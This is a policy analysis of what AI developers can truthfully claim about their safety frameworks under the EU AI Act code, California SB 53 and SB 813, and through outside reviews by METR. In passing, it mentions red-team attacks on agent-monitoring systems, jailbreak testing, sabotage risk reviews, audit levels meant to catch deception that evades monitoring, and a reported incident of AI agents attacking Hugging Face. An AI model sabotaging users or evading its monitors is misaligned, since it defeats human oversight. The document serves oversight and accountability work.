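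A company that hasn't signed the code can still comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance by other adequate means. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which such companies should explain how their measures meet the law, for instance by analysing the gaps between their measures and the code's. These companies may also receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about their methods. Readers might learn more from a published gap analysis than from a signature alone.

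On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, concluded that the code was adequate, meaning that it covers the relevant duties in the AI Act and providers can use it to demonstrate compliance. They did not examine any signatory's framework. The FAA makes the same kind of judgement when it accepts a technical standard as a means of compliance. A developer may therefore write that it has signed "a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate", but "our Commission-assessed framework" would be false. The AI Act also allows the Commission to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, but that approval would also apply only to the code.

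### The code is not a harmonised standard

The code is meant to fill the gap until harmonised standards exist. A signatory may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but doesn't get the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would bring. The code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

As of October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have cited a harmonised standard for the duties of general-purpose model providers, so no current standard seems able to give a developer's safety framework a presumption of conformity under Article 55. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been writing AI standards at the Commission's request, but these are mainly for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A developer that claims its safety framework "meets European AI standards" would have to explain which standards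 it means.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require a provider to take measures and, if necessary, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. During the code's first year, the AI Office had said it would work with signatories that had not yet implemented everything, rather than treat them as having broken the code.

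A claim to follow the code is somewhat more credible now, because the Commission can demand the evidence behind it and punish a misleading answer. But the Commission still doesn't issue certificates of adherence, and its silence is even weaker evidence than the FAA's tacit acceptance, because no rule treats that silence as a decision. The Commission does not appear to have published any decision that a developer's framework meets or breaches the Act, so a developer that said it had "passed EU enforcement" would be treating the absence of a public complaint as a finding in its favour.

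### What the developers' own documents assert

Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded to these laws by publishing a second framework. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework as "our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and added a separate document on 28 May 2026.

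"Compliance framework for SB 53" describes the document's purpose. By publishing it, Anthropic presumably implies that it believes the document achieves that purpose, but it doesn't say that anyone has confirmed this. "Complies with SB 53" would be a stronger claim because it would state that the purpose had been achieved.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a wider range of expressions, which differ in meaning even though a reader could easily take them all to mean "complies".

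| Wording | Where it appears | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" | OpenAI's framework, on SB 53 | Which document OpenAI offers as the one the law requires | Whether the document contains everything the law demands |
| "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" | OpenAI's framework, on several laws | The drafters' purpose | Whether they achieved it |
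| "informed by" | OpenAI's framework, on ISO 42001 and NIST | OpenAI took these documents into account | Which parts it adopted and which it rejected |
| "aligned with" | OpenAI's framework, on ISO 27001 and related standards | OpenAI's security programme resembles the standards in some respects | How closely, and who compared them |
| "responsible for compliance with" | OpenAI's framework, on its legal entities | Who has the duty | Whether that entity fulfils it |
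| "serves as our compliance framework" | Anthropic | What the document is for | Whether it succeeds |

The most definite claim in OpenAI's introduction is that the company fulfils its regulatory obligations. OpenAI makes this claim indirectly, by saying that it developed the document "to explain how we fulfill our regulatory obligations". OpenAI (2026) did something similar when it announced the framework, saying that it explains how the company's practices "align with emerging legal requirements". A promise to explain how a company complies also asserts that it complies, which is easy to miss because the reader's attention is on the explanation.

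"Aligned with" can also understate the facts. OpenAI calls its security programme "aligned with" ISO 27001 and, a page later, lists "ISO 27001 certification" among the ways it checks its security controls. Someone who read only the first phrase would not know that a certifier had been involved. For ISO 42001, OpenAI mentions no certificate and claims only that the standard informed its approach, which is accurate judging by its compliance page.

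OpenAI also describes this document as a public summary of the framework that the EU code requires, so outsiders can't judge from it whether OpenAI adheres to the code. For example, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", including independent evaluators, while the code commits signatories to independent external evaluation of most new models. The full framework may contain a firmer commitment. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". Zhu reproduces a changelog in which Anthropic reported adding "nascent" tiers for that risk in March 2026. Both companies could say that their frameworks align with the code without revealing this difference.

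Aligning with a law can even mean weakening a commitment. Microsoft used to promise an explicit discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve. Its February 2026 version promises one at least every twelve months. According to Zhu, Microsoft described this change in its changelog as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This is true, since SB 53 requires a yearly review. But a reader who saw only the word "align" might well think the law had made Microsoft do more.

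Compliance staff often use "maps to" when a table or set of labels pairs each passage with a requirement. A mapping helps a reader find the relevant passage, but a passage can cover the right subject without meeting the requirement. For example, "Section 4 maps to Measure 3.2" might mean only that both are about evaluations.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, contains such a mapping. A key marks which passages derive from the EU code or the AI Act, which from SB 53, and which from none of these. In the cover note, METR dates the text and warns that it "may not be fully adherent and compliant". METR adds that it doesn't believe the framework is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The text also doesn't represent what METR would recommend if there were no regulation.

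This is a good example of a limited claim because METR names its sources, says how it used them and denies three conclusions that readers might draw from seeing a respected evaluator's name on the cover. The caveat would be more useful if METR said where the template might fall short, since "may not be fully compliant" is true of almost any document. Inside the template, the invented developer writes that its framework "aims to meet or exceed requirements" in both regimes. A company that copied this text without the cover note would leave out the warning that the framework may not fully comply.

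A real developer also has less freedom than METR to admit doubt. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document, so its lawyers will be reluctant to approve a cover note suggesting that its document does not comply. With a voluntary standard, a developer could list the clauses it does not meet without admitting that it broke the law.

### Is there anything definite to enforce?

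Critics of this approach argue that a regulator can't do much with rules that a company wrote for itself. SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer can lower its risk of a penalty by making fewer definite promises.

A review of the frameworks gives the critics some support. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They concluded that vague commitments make the frameworks less useful for holding developers accountable, though they thought low scores might be natural in such a young field. The scores don't measure legal compliance. The critics' point is that a weak framework, even one scoring 18%, could still cover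 all ten subjects in SB 53.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published fuller texts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices. The index finds that the frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

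One of xAI's revisions shows that a text can become harder to enforce even as it sounds more like the law. According to Zhu, xAI's criterion for deploying a model in December 2025 included a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. This limit was very lenient, but anyone with the test results could check whether a model had met it. In June 2026, xAI replaced it with a statement that it applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk, with a margin of security. The new wording is close to the EU code's but sets no numerical limit.

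Developers can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. SB 53 is meant to discourage this by requiring a large developer to publish any materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, argued that it ensures companies can't quietly abandon their commitments. Zhu compared successive versions of frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what had changed. Across eight revisions, the accounts omitted 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they named the general kind of commitment affected but not how it had changed.

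The accounts failed to properly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because Claude models did much of the coding and no human other than Zhu checked it. A justification can satisfy SB 53 by explaining why a framework changed without listing each change. A developer that says "We have always complied with our framework" may be telling the truth partly because it rewrote the framework, so the claim needs to include a version and a date.

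SB 53 does not require a changelog, but Anthropic publishes one for its compliance framework. However, Zhu found that the company had removed the framework's three earlier versions from its portal, so readers could see the list of changes but not compare the texts.

Defenders of SB 53 reply that it was never meant to work like a technical standard. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could entrench ineffective practices, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim, and legislators use the evidence to write better rules. (Some contributors to the report have since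 joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services.)

A framework that a developer writes for itself can create definite duties. OpenAI promises to complete an assessment of its framework at least every twelve months, to publish material updates within 30 days, and to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If the Attorney General found that OpenAI had released a model without documenting why it considered the risks acceptable, that would be fairly strong evidence of a breach.

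OpenAI's more important promise, not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, would be much harder to enforce. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Attorney General could win if internal records showed that OpenAI had judged the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway. But if OpenAI had sincerely but wrongly judged the risk acceptable, it might well have complied with its framework.

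This is less of a problem under European law, because a fine under the AI Act depends on a breach of the Act's own duties. A provider can't escape the duty to mitigate systemic risk by writing a vague framework. That duty is broad, though, and the Commission would still have to show that the provider's measures were inadequate. The code makes this easier by describing adequate measures.

It is also unclear whether a company that breaks its voluntary policy faces a penalty in California. Anthropic and OpenAI each present a separate compliance document as the one SB 53 requires, so a company might argue that breaking its voluntary policy carries no penalty. But SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which arguably also describes the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework.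 OpenAI makes the boundary less clear by stating that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and by referring readers to the Preparedness Framework for governance details. Even if a court held that the voluntary policies were not binding, a materially misleading statement about them could still break the ban on misleading people about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

Verification is the weaker part of SB 53's "trust but verify" approach. The law protects employees who report dangers or violations and requires companies to report incidents. But it does not give any state agency the power to inspect a developer or test its models, and it does not require an independent audit. Some states are now considering or creating schemes for outside evaluators. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem,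 and they treat the level of detail in frameworks as an open question. For now, if a developer skipped an evaluation that its framework promised, the Attorney General would probably hear of it only from an employee or after something had gone wrong.

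## What does an outside review of an AI safety framework amount to?

Some AI developers invite outsiders to check their work even where no law requires it, and can then describe their safety framework as "independently reviewed". That phrase could mean that an outsider tested a model, critiqued the developer's report on the model's risks, checked whether the developer did what its framework promises, or judged whether those promises are good enough. A reader can learn a good deal about a developer from a model test or a critique of a risk report, but neither is a review of the developer's framework.

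### Testing a model

In November 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes published the results of their first joint test, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The institutes are now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and the AI Security Institute.) According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, they compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. The upgraded model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. The testers also used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, and got answers it should have withheld.

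These are measurements with no pass mark. Anthropic could truthfully say that both institutes had tested the upgraded model before its release, but not that the model had "passed government safety testing". The UK institute had already written in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that its evaluations were not comprehensive assessments of safety, that it did not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions. CAISI is part of NIST, which routinely denies that naming a product is an endorsement. The US institute also tested models under voluntary agreements, so its tests were not a form of permission.

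A test can be valuable without being an approval. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes more rigorous outside checks on AI companies, notes that the two institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

Outsiders also test a company's safeguards. METR's publications for 2026 include two such exercises. In one, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the other, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did much the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Either company could truthfully announce "METR has stress-tested our monitoring", but readers would probably assume that the monitoring had held up.

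A reassuring test result is weak evidence about the quality of the developer's framework. A model may score low on tests of dangerous capability simply because it is not very capable, and its developer would then get the same result with a poor framework or none at all.

### Reviewing a risk report

A risk report is a developer's own argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's. The earliest review, METR (2025), covered a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model would deliberately undermine the people using it. Anthropic shared the text with and without its planned redactions, and gave METR further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review were revised several times as a result. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and thought the redactions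 were justified on balance.

METR has distinguished this kind of review from a full assessment, in which it would build its own case for or against a model's safety. Here, Anthropic made the case and METR looked for faults in it. Anthropic could therefore report that METR agreed with that document's assessment of sabotage risk. "METR has assessed our models as safe" would be wrong, partly because the report did not address other risks, such as terrorists using a model to make weapons.

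A review can also find a developer's argument inadequate. METR (2026) examined a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about the danger of AI systems automating AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and how finely they distinguished between answers. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

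Anthropic's conclusion could still be true, even if it was badly supported. The statement "An independent evaluator has reviewed our risk report" was as accurate after this review as after the favourable one in 2025, so a reader learns almost nothing from it unless the developer adds what the reviewer concluded.

A developer should also cite a review only for the version of the text that the reviewer read. METR (2026) published two reviews of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the text dated 11 February and one of a text it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later text, and promised a further review if the update contained changes that materially affected its opinions.

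Readers have to take some of the evidence in an outside review on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a version of the report that includes five passages Anthropic withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions, which helps readers see which conclusions they can't check for themselves.

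### Auditing whether a developer follows its framework

A compliance auditor takes the framework as given and checks whether the developer followed it. If the framework requires certain evaluations before each release, the auditor can pick a release, ask for the records and see whether the evaluations came first. If they did, the developer could say, "Auditor A found that we followed section 3 of version 2 when we released model M." Shortening this to "Auditor A has verified our framework" would be claiming too much, because the auditor checked only one section for one release.

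Published audits of whether a company kept to its safety framework are hard to find. METR's list of its own work, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes evaluations of models, reviews of risk reports and attacks on monitoring systems, but no entry is described as such an audit. This is unfortunate, because such an audit is what would support a developer's claim to comply with SB 53, which makes it unlawful for large developers to break their own frameworks.

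METR has been wary of the word "audit" for some time. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it explained that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its early work on those models consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect the decision to deploy. Even good tests provide little oversight if the evaluator can't influence that decision or warn the public.

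### Judging whether a framework is adequate

A reviewer needs criteria from outside a framework to judge whether it is good enough. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against their own criteria, and the Future of Life Institute did something similar in its index. Neither needed a developer's permission, because anyone can read the published frameworks.

A developer may report an outside reviewer's judgement if it names the criteria and the version of the framework reviewed. Anthropic could say that Stelling and colleagues gave its 2025 framework the highest score of the twelve frameworks they reviewed, about a third of the maximum. Shortening this to "Experts rank our framework first" would be misleading, because readers would be unlikely to guess how low the top score was.

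A company can follow a poor framework faithfully or ignore a good one, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. Auditors can already compare a company's practices with its own policies, but comparing them with best practice is harder because the industry hasn't settled what that is.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two reviewers can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits. However, the levels also show how limited their present work is.

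| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | A conclusion it might support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through an interface for sending it requests; written statements from the company; some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that need skilled effort to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
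| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internal workings; safety documents; records of decisions; staff in several departments | The company's capability tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, staff and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
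| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice by several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely novel ways of evading the checks |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to take the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements and looks for glaring problems. At AAL-2, the auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers itself. The two higher levels are designed to catch companies that are lying, which an auditor can hardly do with documents the company selected.

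A higher level means a more thorough audit, not a better result for the company. An auditor with years of unrestricted access could conclude at AAL-3 that the company's safeguards are terrible. A developer that advertised "We have achieved AAL-2" would therefore be leaving out what the auditor found.

The lower levels also allow what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but the reader draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's public chatbot is well protected. The company may also have an internal model with fewer restrictions and access to more tools. It may loosen a filter on the chatbot a week later. Or it may store the model's weights on a poorly secured server, so that a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards. In each case, the auditor's finding was correct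 when it was made but is weak evidence of the company's overall risk.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing work at AAL-1. They counted METR's 2025 review of the sabotage report among the first audits at that level, but conceded that such work would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. They roughly estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that.

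### METR's work inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement that gives METR, an outside evaluator, much more than a few weeks' use of a model. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly equivalent to the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

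METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require redactions within narrowly defined categories. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. METR has also promised that its report will describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations.

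The right to dispute redactions is the most useful of these terms for outsiders, who otherwise couldn't tell whether a report left out a trade secret or something embarrassing. It lets METR warn readers that something relevant is missing, and Anthropic has to weigh each redaction against the publicity a dispute would bring.

These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic could call both organisations "independent evaluators", but of the two, only METR can publish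 a critical review without its permission.

The agreement followed hard bargaining. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies worried that embedded evaluators might carry secrets to their rivals. Anthropic replied that seeking significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether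 it has made major redactions.

A developer that has a say in a report's text can change the impression it gives without changing the findings. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises the Reuters reporting, gives an example from the investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public data, though the researchers maintained that the main conclusions had not changed. They may well be right, but tone and emphasis often determine what a journalist takes from a long document.

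Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fairly describes the daily work, but a bank examiner represents an authority that can punish the bank, and the bank can't remove the examiner. METR has no such authority and works at Anthropic by invitation. It does have some financial independence, since it accepts no payment for assessing risks, although companies give it free access to their models.

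Nobody appears to have assigned this review an assurance level. Judging by METR's access, it could reach AAL-2 if METR's staff spend months gathering their own evidence and talk to people across the company. It would fall short of AAL-3, which requires full access to the models and the authority to examine anything. Anthropic can truthfully say that METR has employee-level access to its systems, but whether that is good news about the systems themselves depends on what METR finds.

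### How SB 813 went from certificates to voluntary assessments

California's SB 813 began as a plan to certify AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version, under which the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify models and applications. If a certified model then injured somebody or damaged their property, the developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the claimant's allegations are true. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct.

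The committee's analysis criticised the bill. A would-be certifier would have audited its own independence from the AI industry, and the bill set no threshold for how independent it had to be. The Attorney General could not have modified a certifier's plan. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself. The committee also objected to the legal immunity, because it gives companies less reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear their own losses.

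CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a page that collects the bill's successive versions, shows that legislators retreated in stages. They first replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, so an injured person could still have won by proving otherwise. Later they dropped both the presumption and the certifying bodies.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the bill as it stood by June 2026. The bill would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for complying with California law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceed the minimum. The state would have designated the most capable auditors as "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, to assess systems against the advanced standards. The commission would also have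 had to state prominently that publishing a standard was not a recommendation or endorsement by the state of any AI system or model.

That version could take effect only if legislators also passed AB 1405, a separate bill for a state registry of AI auditors. A registry can make auditors easier to find and discipline, but an auditor's listing would provide no information about the systems it had audited.

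The law enacted in September 2026 is even more modest. It omits the commission and the two kinds of standard, and it doesn't depend on AB 1405. The state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them by 1 January 2028. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

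The no-endorsement clause remained in the enacted text, where it appears twice. Section 8898.1(e) requires the agency to state prominently on its website that publishing its requirements or criteria does not constitute "recommendation or endorsement by the state of any AI system or model". Section 8898.4(a)(2) applies the same disclaimer to the whole chapter.

Both clauses mention systems and models but not the IVOs. This is probably deliberate, because designation resembles accreditation: the agency recognises that an IVO has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The clauses don't mention safety frameworks either. If a designated IVO reviewed a framework, the developer could truthfully announce that "a California-designated organisation" had done so. A hurried reader could easily take this to mean that California had endorsed the framework, and neither clause explicitly rules out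 that reading.

Most of the original legal protection is gone. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer can present the audit in court and still lose.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes California's law as the first of its kind in the country and gives its effective date as 1 January. Developers can't yet benefit from it because the agency has a further year to write the criteria. Until the agency designates an independent verification organization (IVO), no company can truthfully claim that an IVO has verified anything. Illinois's SB 315 is more demanding because it provides for annual audits from 2028, which could let a developer report a dated finding about its compliance.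 In California, a developer can choose never to seek verification.

### What the White House accord promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

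The accord commits its signatories to outside checks but gives no clear instructions on how to carry them out, according to RBC-Ukraine. A company could presumably satisfy it with a thorough investigation or with a short review by a firm of its choice. In an open letter, more than 200 researchers have asked for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for auditors against retaliation by the companies.

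A signatory may truthfully say that it has promised to use an external auditor. If it said "Our safety programme follows the White House accord", it would be making a claim about its conduct, and the claim would be vague because the accord leaves so much open. Calling its framework "White House-approved" would be false, because the president signed an agreement with the companies and did not assess their frameworks.

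### Should somebody certify models before release?

A voluntary review requires the developer's consent, and the least careful developers have the most reason to refuse. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly committee, Amodei argued for compulsory tests instead. He compared AI models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposed regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for dangers in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The authorities could block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards. In Dublin in October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also argued for certification before release.

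There is also an economic argument for a compulsory check. Brundage and colleagues point out that a responsible developer pays for expensive safety work, while a careless one can make similar claims at lower cost. Customers can't tell them apart, so the market may reward the careless one. A compulsory check would remove much of that advantage if the careless developer could fail it.

The comparison with the FAA is loose. The FAA decides for itself whether a design complies with the rules. In the detailed proposals that Anthropic published alongside the essay, the independent evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, question its staff and publish a review that includes its disagreements. This would be a compulsory version of what METR already does. The review would be an opinion, and a public authority would still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable before it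 could refuse a release.

Nobody has agreed on that level, which is the most serious objection to certification now. In 2024, Anthropic wrote that it was not obvious what standards would be appropriate or effective, and that the way to find out was to build a prototype and learn from it. Its position has changed because it thinks the dangers have arrived, which makes regulation more urgent but does not supply the missing criteria. When the FAA writes special conditions for a novel feature, established rules already cover the rest of the aircraft, whereas an AI regulator would be writing special conditions for nearly the whole product.

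Certifiers may be able to start with narrower questions. A certifier could probably say whether a model's safeguards withstood a specified set of attacks, even if it could not yet say whether the model was safe to release. The danger is that the public would take the narrower claim to mean that the model was safe.

Models also change much faster than aircraft. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, when a developer retrains a model, gives it new tools or adjusts a filter. They suggest attaching explicit conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. This would keep certificates accurate, but a developer that updates its product every week might go much of the year without a valid one unless most of the checks were automated.

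Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators, and The Indian Express reports that existing contracts can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Legislators could fix this more easily than the lack of criteria, for example by having a public body assign evaluators or pay them from a levy on developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, similar to the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

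Critics mainly fear that a certificate would make people less careful. The financial industry has had professional auditors and detailed standards for decades, yet auditors failed to stop the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. Certifying an AI model would invite the same mistake, and hospitals and armies might act on the certificate.

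This argument is stronger against some forms of certification than others. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, victims would have lost their claims if a private body had mistakenly certified the model. Under the enacted version, a court can weigh an audit along with other evidence. If a regulator could block dangerous releases, and developers stayed liable for harm done by the models it let through, certification could prevent some disasters without excusing developers for the rest.

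## Do readers take a conformity claim for official approval?

Researchers have studied how people interpret official-sounding claims mainly by asking consumers about drugs and dietary supplements. Many of those consumers thought official approval established more than it does. Many also assumed that an authority had approved products it had never examined, and disclaimers did little to correct them. There is much less evidence on AI, and people who read AI safety frameworks differ considerably from the consumers in these studies.

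### What people infer from "FDA approved"

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin surveyed 2,944 US adults online about prescription drugs. According to Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011), a press release from the journal that published the study, a quarter of them wrongly believed that the FDA approves only drugs without serious side effects, and more than a third that it approves only "extremely effective" drugs. The questions were true/false, so some wrong answers may have been guesses. The sample was fairly good, since about two-thirds of the people approached took part.

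These participants correctly believed that the FDA examines evidence before approving drugs, but they overestimated what approval requires. The FDA can approve a drug that has a modest benefit and some serious side effects. Similarly, someone who reads about an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could correctly assume that an outsider had audited the company but imagine a far stricter standard.

Schwartz and Woloshin also ran a randomised trial with the same people. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one approved because it lowered cholesterol and the other because it reduced heart attacks. Lower cholesterol is a *surrogate outcome*, a measurement used in place of the result patients care about, though it doesn't always lead to that result. They also chose between a newly approved heartburn drug and one approved eight years earlier. For each pair, one group got no explanation and another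 got a short one, such as "It takes time to establish the safety of new drugs." A third group got advice on which drug to ask for, and for the cholesterol drugs it got the explanation too.

| What participants did | No explanation | Explanation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug that reduced heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Would ask for that drug if their doctor recommended the other | 49% | 58% | 61% |
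| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |
| Said the older heartburn drug was safer | 31% | 45% | 46% |

A brief explanation shifted choices by 12 and 19 percentage points, and telling people what to do added almost nothing. But nearly half of those who read the explanation about new drugs still chose the new one. The choices were hypothetical, and the survey put the explanation in front of participants, which is not how most people come across a label. All four drugs had FDA approval, so the trial shows that people can learn to look beyond an approval, but it did not measure how persuasive the word "approved" is.

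Cherla found something similar in a later experiment on new cancer drugs. The share of participants willing to take the drug fell from 67.4% to 57.3% after they learned about a weakness in the evidence. The largest drop, 14.6 points, came when people learned that the FDA had approved the drug based on an unvalidated surrogate outcome.

A management system certificate is also a kind of surrogate outcome, since good procedures don't always reduce the risk. These experiments suggest that people don't notice such a gap between a surrogate and the real outcome by themselves, but often take it seriously once somebody points it out.

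### Disclaimers on dietary supplements

In the United States, companies can sell dietary supplements without first showing the FDA that they work. A label with a health-related claim generally has to include the sentence "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration" and say that the product is not intended to treat or prevent any disease. This disclaimer is similar to a no-approval statement, which says that no authority has approved, certified or endorsed the thing described.

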